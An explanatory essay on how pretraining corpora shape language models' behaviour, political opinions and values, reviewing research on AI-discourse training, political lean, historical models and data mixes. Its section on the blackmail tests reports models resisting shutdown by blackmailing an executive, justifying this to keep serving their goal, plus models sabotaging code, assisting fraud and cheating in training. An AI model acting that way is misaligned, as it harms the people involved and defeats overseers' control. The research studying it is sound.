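In the test, a model chooses between two lettered answers. This measures what the model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which Tice and colleagues describe as a propensity, not a capacity to carry anything out. The right answers are also easy to spot. GPT-5.2 picked the bad option in under 1% of cases when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and in 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions are therefore clear, but any model that roughly knows the difference can score well by picking the answers a good AI would give. The best evidence that the test measures more than the ability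 to recognise those answers is that models with emergent misalignment, which misbehave in open conversation, score much worse on it.

A more serious problem is that the researchers built the documents from the test scenarios. A model trained on thousands of stories about an AI declining to subvert its successor should do well on a question about subverting a successor. The held-out scenarios address this only in part. They come from the same field and question-writer and use the same two-option format, so they show that the training carries over from one set of AI safety dilemmas to another. In a broader personality test, the documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely changed ordinary traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the difference.

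The researchers also trained only one model per condition, because pretraining is expensive. The eight versions of each question show how much the wording matters, but not how much two models trained on the same corpus would differ. I expect the 36-point drop would appear again if the experiment were repeated, but I'm not confident the 6-point rise would.

Results from small models also call for caution, and it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the effect in larger ones. Tice and colleagues cite work suggesting that pretraining has a stronger influence on larger models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report a related worry from Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who doubted that public discussion of misaligned AI causes much misalignment. He worries that a model's corpus may give it much darker expectations of superhuman AI than of a chatbot, so the problem could grow once models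 start to classify themselves as superhuman.

### Claude and the blackmail tests

Anthropic came to a similar view by looking for the cause of a failure in its own, much larger models. In its 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues set out two main explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from the base model and post-training had failed to remove it.

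The researchers attributed the misalignment mostly to the base model. When they ran a reduced version of Anthropic's post-training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off, which is hard to explain if the rewards encouraged blackmail. Nearly all of the company's safety training at the time was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools such as an email account. A test with other names also supported the base-model explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate under its own name was still high.

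Kutasov and colleagues conclude that in unfamiliar situations the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as people usually write such stories. Post-training had taught it how Claude behaves in chat, but little about how an AI behaves when it learns an executive's secrets. The conclusion is compatible with the view of Hubinger, who co-wrote the post, that post-training outweighs the corpus, since post-training gave the model little guidance here.

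If the model misbehaves because of its expectations about AI, then changing those expectations should change its behaviour, even without new examples of good conduct in conversation. To test this, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, then gave it the same ordinary conversations as a comparison model. The misalignment rate dropped significantly, though none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test situations. With a larger dataset that mixed stories with documents discussing the constitution, the researchers report that blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories that showed good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, cut misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

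Example conversations were even more efficient, using much less text. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice reduced that to about 1%. The two results aren't exactly comparable because their starting points differ.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the benefit lasts by putting four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. Three had first trained on documents about the constitution, and the versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead. Critics have objected that this reinforcement learning covered only harmlessness tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because they seemed most likely to reduce misalignment, so the later training had the same aim as the documents. Commercial reinforcement learning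 mostly rewards completing tasks. In the post's sample reasoning, the model justifies blackmail on the grounds that it can't serve its assigned goal if someone switches it off, and rewards for reaching goals could well strengthen that reasoning. The objection seems right to me as a limit on the result, and the researchers partly grant it, saying that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

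Another objection is that the tests can't distinguish a model that has adopted the values from one that has learned something that only matches them in test scenarios. Some evidence supports this. After training, models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This result should be discounted somewhat, because the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in other situations more often than later models did. Eliminating blackmail also did not end the wider problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels while working as autonomous agents.

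Some related experiments support the general mechanism, though they don't repeat either study. Brazilek and Tidmarsh summarise 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model that had learned to cheat in realistic training became broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training made it behave in chat, but not when it worked as an agent. Training with pretraining-style documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character removed the wider misalignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists a companion project on midtraining with documents about a model's intended character. Because the blackmail study also came from Anthropic, both projects are weaker confirmation than a repeat by an outside group with its own models and tests. The contrary examples that Baines and colleagues used remain the main reason to doubt that the effect lasts.

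### What Anthropic measured and what it believes

None of Anthropic's experiments removed stories about evil AI from Claude's corpus, so none of them measured the effect of those stories. The researchers found that the base model was the more likely source of the behaviour, that the AI's name mattered, and that stories about good AI helped. These findings don't show that stories about evil AI caused the behaviour, because the corpus is also full of people who blackmail each other, in thrillers and in court reports, and a model that treats the scenario as a drama could have learned blackmail from them. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

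News reports stated Anthropic's explanation for Claude's blackmail attempts more firmly than Anthropic had. On X, the company wrote that it believed "the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil", a sentence missing from its shorter blog post. The Indian Express article *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quoted the post accurately but also reported that the company had traced the problem to such text. Leistner (2026) kept the words "We believe" in the article but not in its headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. The Next Web (2026) attributed the explanation to Anthropic and quoted its statement of belief, but also stated as fact that "Claude did what the stories said it would do".

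Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of shifting responsibility to the internet at large. The accusation is fairer to the slogan than to the research, in which the company plainly acknowledges that its own safety training had left a gap. Anthropic also chose the corpus. The closest thing to a direct test of the belief is the filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues, where removing good and bad text about AI together had an effect of 14 points in a small base model. That makes Anthropic's explanation plausible for Claude but doesn't show how much of the 96% it accounts for.

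### Does fiction carry over?

Most of the writing that people blame for bad AI behaviour is fiction, and so is much of what Anthropic used to correct it. There's a reasonable argument that neither should matter much. The essayist Gwern, in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, suspects that fiction sways models far less per token than nonfiction does. A model trained on the Harry Potter novels learns many facts about wizards, but also learns that they hold only inside those novels, so it doesn't recommend the Floo Network as real transport. Gwern concludes that models associate whatever an author puts into fiction with that fictional world. He adds that texts posing as descriptions of a real future AI usually fail to sway models too, because a model can infer when and by whom they were written.

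The Floo Network shows that models keep fictional facts separate from real ones, but not that fiction leaves their character unaffected. A reader who knows that dragons aren't real can still pick up an idea of courage from a story about one. Research using influence functions had already linked a model's reluctance to be shut down to science fiction in its training data. Gwern cites the same research, but as a sign that models recognise a science-fictional question and answer it as science fiction.

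Anthropic's result counts against the strong form of his argument. Models trained on its stories behaved better, even though the stories were clearly fictional and weren't about the test situations. A subtler form is still possible because the tests are also fictional. A model might learn from fiction how to act when a prompt resembles fiction, and act differently in a real office. Anthropic's 2025 study offers slight evidence against this. Claude blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. One would expect the reverse if it had only been playing along with a story. But a character in a thriller also believes its situation is real, and a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, so I wouldn't give this finding much weight.

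The fiction test by Tice and colleagues gives only weak support for Gwern. During midtraining, they gave models with filtered corpora one of two kinds of story. One set, 881 million tokens long, rewrote public-domain novels to include a friendly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose only name was a special marker in the text. Both did much worse than the scenario-based documents. When the researchers told the model that it was the being in the stories, its rate was lower than the unfiltered model's, which they take as some evidence that stories can shape a persona other than the AI assistant. This evidence is thin because filtering alone had already lowered the rate.

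The successful documents also included fiction, such as science-fiction passages and film plots, but nearly every sentence in them concerned an AI facing a hard choice of the kind in the test. Most of the text in the rewritten novels went to plot, scenery and other people, and a loyal AI companion seldom has to decide whether to deceive its makers. Tice and colleagues suggest both of these explanations, and add that a model of 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation. Anthropic used a much smaller set of stories, but it trained larger models on them, and the stories showed an AI acting on stated principles and often gave its reasons.

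Fiction about AI probably does affect how AI behaves, and a story's content seems to matter more than whether it is labelled as fiction. A story helps if an AI in it has to make a difficult decision and the narration explains the choice, but it does little if the AI is merely pleasant in the background. Anthropic's researchers are unsure about this, however, and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

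Gwern's other point is harder to answer. Developers often give extra weight to nonfiction such as Wikipedia, but he can't recall a fiction collection that got the same treatment. Anthropic's 14 million tokens of stories worked when it trained on them in a concentrated block after pretraining. A novel that appears once among trillions of tokens has no such advantage unless a developer singles it out.

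## Do models take over the opinions and morals of the people who wrote the text?

The retired nurse's essay is about doctors and patients, and most published writing has as little to do with AI. If such writing influences a model, it does so by passing on opinions about medicine, taxes, marriage or God. The experiments with documents about AI assistants can't show whether this happens, because those documents described the character the model would later play. A newspaper column on abortion shows only what one columnist thinks, and a base model can learn to imitate her and her opponents equally well. It isn't obvious why the assistant should then side with either.

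### Changing only the politics of the corpus

The best evidence that models adopt the political leanings of their training text comes from an experiment that varied the text and held everything else fixed. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) started with two models from 2019. RoBERTa fills in missing words, and GPT-2 continues text as today's models do. The researchers further trained a separate copy of each model on each of six collections of about equal size. Each collection held left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. A classifier had removed hateful posts, so the experiment tested the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

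The researchers then gave each version the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers". The test produces a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). For RoBERTa, they left a blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to words like "agree" and "oppose" for filling it.

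Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news text changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. These averages are 3% to 8% of the 20-point scale. Training RoBERTa on a larger amount of partisan text, or on the same text more times, didn't push it to the extremes. The researchers suspect that what a model learned in its original pretraining is hard to override.

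They also split each collection at January 20, 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration. Models trained on the later text usually ended up further from the political centre than models trained on the earlier text. This result bears most directly on present culture, since the kind of source stayed the same and only the years changed.

The shifts also affected how well the models detected hate speech. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on this task with identical examples. The version pretrained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, and the version pretrained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. The right-leaning Reddit version did best on hate speech against white people, with 86.9. These gaps are small, but nobody had told the models to treat the groups differently.

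Both models are tiny by current standards, and neither had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. The partisan text also came in one block at the end, which exaggerates its effect. Critics of the political compass test say its statements are vague and its scoring tilts libertarian, and it covers mostly Western debates.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) offers some evidence from newer models, with up to 14 billion parameters. The training text consisted of people's reactions to situations, from which a reader could infer an underlying belief. After training, six models favoured that belief 14 to 23 percentage points more often on kinds of test items that were not in the training text. Dropping the items most similar to the training text changed these figures by about two points at most. It matters that a model can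 learn a belief from reactions, because most people publish complaints, praise and jokes far more often than statements of principle. However, this was again concentrated training.

### Comparing a model with a population

The political compass gives a model a position but doesn't identify the people whose opinions it shares. To find that out, researchers reuse questions from public opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter. This gave them percentages to compare with the poll results for the whole US public or for any of 60 groups within it.

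The comparison should take into account how far a model's answers are from the group's. Suppose a poll asks how much people trust their doctor, and the possible answers are "a great deal", "some" and "not at all". In one group, 50% choose the first answer, 30% the second and 20% the third. Model A gives 20%, 30% and 50%, and model B gives 20%, 60% and 20%. A simple count of mismatches would rate the models equally, because each has 30 percentage points on the wrong answer. But model B is closer to the group, because its misplaced points are on "some", which is nearer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is.

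Santurkar and colleagues therefore number the answers in order and measure how far the points have to travel. For model A, 30 points travel two steps, from the third answer to the first, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. For model B, 30 points travel one step, and the distance is 0.3. Statisticians call this the 1-Wasserstein distance. With three answers it can't exceed 2, which would mean that the whole group had chosen one end of the scale and the model the other. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score:

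score = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

Model A scores 0.70 and model B 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. A model's final score for a group is its average over all the questions.

By this measure, the models' answers matched those of the US public about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other. The table gives scores for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI post-trained with human feedback.

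| Americans who call themselves | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model was about equally close to liberals and conservatives and slightly closer to moderates. The post-trained model was closest to liberals, but further from every group than the base model was. OpenAI published little about how it made either one, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, the four base models in the study show roughly the same pattern, and the post-trained ones tend to lean towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

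This doesn't show that the corpus contributes no political lean and post-training adds all of it. A base model that has no clear preference among the answers spreads its probability over all of them, which puts it close to any divided group, so its balance may be partly uncertainty. Post-training also makes answers more lopsided. Text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Americans does, so some of its distance from every group comes from overconfidence and would remain whichever way its answers leaned.

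The leanings also varied by subject. Models that were liberal on most topics gave conservative answers on religion. Every model poorly reflected the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped only a little.

### The world beyond the United States

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to 2,556 questions from two international surveys, using a different distance measure. They tested one Anthropic assistant, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

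On some questions, the model's answers were far from everyone's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When the question asked how a Russian would answer, that figure rose to 73.9%, more than twice the share of Russians who gave that answer. The model seemed to have learned a stereotype of Russian morals rather than the range of views Russians hold. Even when the questions were in Russian, its answers were not closest to those of Russians.

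Most of this model's pretraining text was English, and the people who rated its answers during post-training were mainly North Americans, so either could explain the result. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of reinforcement learning from human ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, which points towards the corpus or something else that stayed the same throughout. This finding fits the American study if the corpus largely determines which countries a model resembles, while post-training affects which people within those countries it resembles. Neither study tested that explanation.

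### How far answers depend on the question

Critics doubt that a questionnaire reveals anything stable enough to call an opinion. A model may change its answer when someone rewords the question or reorders the options, and some models favour certain answer positions whatever the content. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also lists refusals and invalid answers as problems. The paper studies the models that developers use to score answers during reinforcement learning. If these models agree more with some social groups than others, that could influence the finished assistant. How well they match different groups is an open question.

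Random instability would blur the results without favouring any side. A shift towards the politics of whoever is asking would be worse. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) sets out a way to detect such a shift. The design presents a model with the same issue in terms typical of the left or the right, builds one side's assumption into the question, or keeps the question fixed and adds information about the user. If the model consistently moved towards the side that the wording suggests, part of the measured "opinion" would have come from the question.

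Researchers can reduce the problem by asking many times. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and shuffled answers, and their results held. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, went much further. They took 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated and a reversed version, combined these with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always takes the same side gets a score near 1 or −1, and one that wavers gets a score near 0. An answer that stays consistent across these variations reflects at least a stable tendency, although a tendency to agree or disagree with short statements may still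 differ from what the model does when someone asks for advice.

### Matching a model's stances to its corpus

Ceron and colleagues also examined the training text, which nobody outside the company can do for a commercial model. They took random samples from the non-overlapping corpora of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They excluded code and mathematics and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

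| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

In every collection, at least about 94% of the documents had no clear political lean, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones among the rest. Left-leaning documents gave more attention to minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones to taxation, Christianity, gun laws and legal questions about abortion. Language models labelled the documents and may have leanings of their own, but a check against the known politics of news websites found an imbalance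 in the same direction. The labelling models also tended to mistake left-leaning documents for neutral ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

The researchers then measured which side the documents took on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and environmental protection, and compared this with the models' own answers. The two agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.88 across the corpus-model pairs they tested (1 would be a perfect match). For Olmo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 or more in the base model and rose only to 0.96 after training on example conversations. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave so many invalid answers. The corpora barely favoured either side on law and order, and the same was true of most of the models.

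This is good evidence that much of the political direction was there before post-training. But as the researchers point out, the correlation can't show that the corpus caused it. The comparison covers only eight issues. The pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's stances would probably match Olmo's corpus nearly as well as its own. The correlation would be high even if the models' opinions came from another source with the same outlook.

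Post-training text is one such source, since it leans the same way and is more one-sided. Law and order offers a small test. The preference pairs took a clearer stance on it than nearly all the other text, but the models trained on them showed almost no stance. This is slight evidence that the views come from the corpus, though it covers only one issue in one family of models. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models' views on US Supreme Court cases with those in their training text and likewise found no significant correlation with the post-training data. Ceron and colleagues cite the same work as showing a strong correlation with pretraining text.

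### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can study how a corpus affects a model's morals by training a model only on text from another period. Several groups now do this with historical writing. The best-known model is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) warn users that the model "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on" and can therefore give offensive answers.

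The clearest examples of period attitudes come from smaller models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Two of them were given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" and continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stock figure of the time. The larger one imitated a population study with invented numbers. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province and, three lines away, gave the province's total Jewish population as only 82,000. A neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", produced a birth notice. The prejudice appeared when the prompt raised the subject, but these are single samples and don't show how often it would appear in ordinary use.

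*TimeCapsule* (2026) measured how closely a model of nineteenth-century English internally associated fifty words from the period's talk of civilisation and empire. "Progress" was close to "empire", "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", whereas in a modern model it was close to "improvement" and "machine". The moral content here is in the associations of a single word, so a writer who used "progress" in 1870 would have passed on its link to empire without arguing for it.

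Talkie's attitudes are less well documented. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie doubts there will be a second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) includes its advice that a gentleman should call on a lady no more than once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer. This advice is weaker evidence than it looks, because Talkie's developers had post-trained it on etiquette manuals.

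In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) measured how Talkie's moral views affect people. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to Talkie or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They also turned 12 questions from old opinion polls into unfinished sentences. For example, a 1936 question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her became a sentence about such a woman taking a job. Participants guessed whether their model would call this good, bad or neither, and why.

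Before the exercise, both groups thought that people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Participants who used Talkie then lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those who used GPT-5.5 lowered it from 5.54 to 5.39. So Talkie's verdicts, or the way it gave them, were noticeably worse than participants had expected of the past. The researchers can't separate the effect of old text from the effect of a weaker model with a different style. They also stress that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

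Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes teams in Zurich and Mannheim that hope to use this kind of model to reconstruct that. But *Chronologic* (2026) points out that the surviving written record is a biased sample, and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. Talkie also doesn't keep to one date. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* found that it sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. An opinion from Talkie could therefore belong to any decade in a long period.

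Modern views can also enter through post-training. Levine and colleagues had Claude judge Talkie's answers, which they say inevitably pulls Talkie's behaviour towards the present. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, reduced this problem for their model, whose text ends in 1913, by restricting every answer in its post-training to words found in historical documents.

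Even so, historical models show how much can change when the whole corpus does, and they could show it more precisely. Talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation, and *talkie 13b*, talkie-lm's official list of the models, offers it for controlled comparisons. In their announcement, Levine and colleagues compared the two on language, arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. Asking both base models old survey questions about marriage, work and religion would show how far a complete change of corpus and era can move a model's morals, without the influence of post-training.

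### Models from different countries

Commercial models' opinions also differ by country. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) avoided questionnaires because of the problem with wording. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, with a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then judged how favourable the description was. The researchers did this in each of the six official languages of the United Nations that a model supported.

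The largest pattern in the results, a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Models tended towards the progressive end when prompted in English, French or Spanish. American models prompted in English were more positive than Chinese models prompted in Chinese about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

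The effect of language here is compatible with the earlier finding that asking in Russian did not make the Anthropic assistant give answers like those of Russians, because the two studies measured different things. A model's answers can shift somewhat when the language changes and still be closer to American opinion than to Russian.

Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes, because most of the developers had disclosed too little about how they built their models. Chinese and American companies make different choices about the training corpus, including how much state media goes into it, and about the example conversations and the standards for rating answers. Comparing the finished models shows the combined effect of these choices, but not how much each one contributed.

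When one model in the study answers in two languages, its parameters are the same both times, so a difference between its answers probably comes partly from the text it learned from in each language. Developers also post-train in several languages, though, which could contribute to the difference. But Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the range of American models when both answered in English. Gemini was more favourable towards people associated with equality and sustainability, and Grok towards people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The open corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied had nearly the same politics despite different filtering. If the two companies' web text is similarly alike, the gap between Gemini and Grok comes mostly from later choices. All 19 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since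 released newer ones.

### How much of a model's opinion belongs to its corpus

No study gives the percentage of a model's political stances that the corpus explains, and squaring the average correlation of 0.88 doesn't provide it. The result, 0.77, describes how closely two sets of eight numbers line up. It would also include whatever post-training contributed, since the post-training text leans the same way as the corpus.

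What is already present in a base model can be attributed to the corpus. This includes the general direction of its stances on broad policy questions, the associations of its words and, in historical models, prejudices that a prompt can draw out. Feng and colleagues changed the text, so the shift they produced certainly came from the corpus. It averaged less than a tenth of the scale, but it came from only a few collections added late to small models. The effect of the entire original corpus must be larger, but nobody has measured it separately.

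Other traits come mostly from the developer, including near-unanimous answers, refusals to take a side, and probably much of the difference between rival assistants from one country. Post-training can also strengthen a lean that came from the corpus, and then the result can't sensibly be assigned to one or the other. An opinion that is common in the corpus and that the developer approves of would be strong in the finished model, and it would look the same from outside whichever influence was greater.

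Properly measuring how much each cause contributes would require a version of the experiment by Tice and colleagues in which the corpora differ only in their politics. Ceron and colleagues leave it to later research to find out what happens when developers change the text.

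## Whose writing fills the corpora?

If a model's opinions lean the way its corpus does, it matters who wrote the corpus. A group's share of the training text depends on how much its members put online, how much of that the crawler collects and the filters keep, and how often the developer repeats what remains. The usual answer, that models learn from English speakers because most of the web is in English, leaves out the last two factors.

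Suppose nurses and programmers each publish a million pages. The filters keep 10% of the nurses' pages and 30% of the programmers', and the developer then uses each surviving programming page three times. The model reads 100,000 pages by nurses and 900,000 by programmers, though both groups wrote the same amount. (The numbers are invented, but the filtering and repetition behind them are routine.)

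### What the mix did to Wikipedia in GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 dates from 2020, but it is still a good example because OpenAI published the makeup of its training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists five sources, their sizes and the share of training each one supplied. The third column below is calculated from the sizes.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available tokens | Share of training | Times read |
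|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82.2% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11.0% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available text but 3% of the training tokens, so OpenAI raised its share fivefold. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so Wikipedia's share was 9 billion, enough to cover its 3 billion tokens three times. The published figure is 3.4, and rounding in the other columns could account for the difference. For WebText2, the same calculation gives about 3.5 instead of the published 2.9, a larger gap than rounding explains. Training covered less than half of the general web text. A sentence on Wikipedia therefore appeared in training nearly eight times as often, on average, as a sentence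 on an ordinary web page.

WebText2 was repeated almost as often, and Reddit users determined which pages it included. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a page qualified if someone had linked to it from Reddit and the link had earned at least three karma, the site's count of approving votes. In 2018, the retired nurse's essay would not have qualified without such a link, even if it had a thousand readers outside Reddit.

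*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind tested seven mixes of training data for its Gopher model and kept the one that did well on all four of its tests. Books made up a little under 30% of that mix, against 16% for GPT-3 a year earlier, a difference that reflects the laboratories' choices rather than a jump in the number of books being written.

The share of training text from each source still changes quickly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a pretraining mix with over 95% web text and about 1.5% academic papers. In Olmo 3, released later the same year, Ettinger and colleagues cut web pages to 76.1% and raised academic documents to 13.6%, mostly by extracting text from scientific PDFs. They also tripled the available code, which made up 6.9% of the mix. The remaining web pages were longer, averaging about 1,430 tokens, compared with 840 in the pool the team started from.

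Commercial developers rarely publish such tables, but researchers can estimate some of the mix from their tokenizers. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build one by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what was in the sample. From that order, *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that text in languages other than English made up 3.2% of the tokenizer sample for GPT-3.5 and 39.0% for GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5, 62.6% was code. A developer might not use the same mix for the tokenizer and the model, so these are indirect estimates of the model's training data.

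### Languages and countries

English was the main language of 40.58% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot, compared with 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*). Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compared an earlier count with the number of speakers. English had 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, while Arabic had 0.7% and 4.1%, so English had about thirteen times as many pages per speaker.

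Common Crawl says its data has always been biased towards English. It is less certain how far the web as a whole shares that bias. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) counts each language of a multilingual site and puts English at only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, had predicted a low figure and announced the result as a vindication, so an independent repeat would be welcome. But developers train on what the crawler collects, so the relevant figure for them is the 40% English share in its data.

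Developers then change the proportions again. An English-only filter like Olmo 3's removes nearly all text in other languages. A multilingual project must decide what to keep from each language. FineWeb-2, an open corpus that covers languages other than English, is a common starting point. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, lists the share of FineWeb-2's documents in each language. Russian has 13.3%, Mandarin 12.7%, German 9.4%, Spanish 8.9%, Japanese 8.2% and French 7.3%. These six languages make up about 60% of the corpus, and Standard Arabic makes up 1.3%.

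At the low end, *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of models, lists Common Crawl shares of 0.013% for Kyrgyz, 0.010% for Tagalog, 0.009% for Khmer and 0.003% for Maltese. Tagalog's share is so low because people in the Philippines mostly use English online. Filipinos are therefore better represented than Tagalog's share suggests, but the corpus lacks whatever they say only in Tagalog.

Some languages don't appear in the count at all. Common Crawl identifies languages with a program that recognises 160 of the roughly 7,000 that people speak. Common Crawl reported in 2026 that such programs still often mislabel web text. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes a corpus that covers 2,282 languages, but its makers class only 155 of them as having a high or medium amount of text.

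In a small language, all the news in a corpus can come from a single publisher. *Infini-News* (2026), an index of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, contains millions of articles a month in each of English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian. The small languages it examines have ten thousand to a million times fewer. In some months the crawler found one eligible publisher, and in others none.

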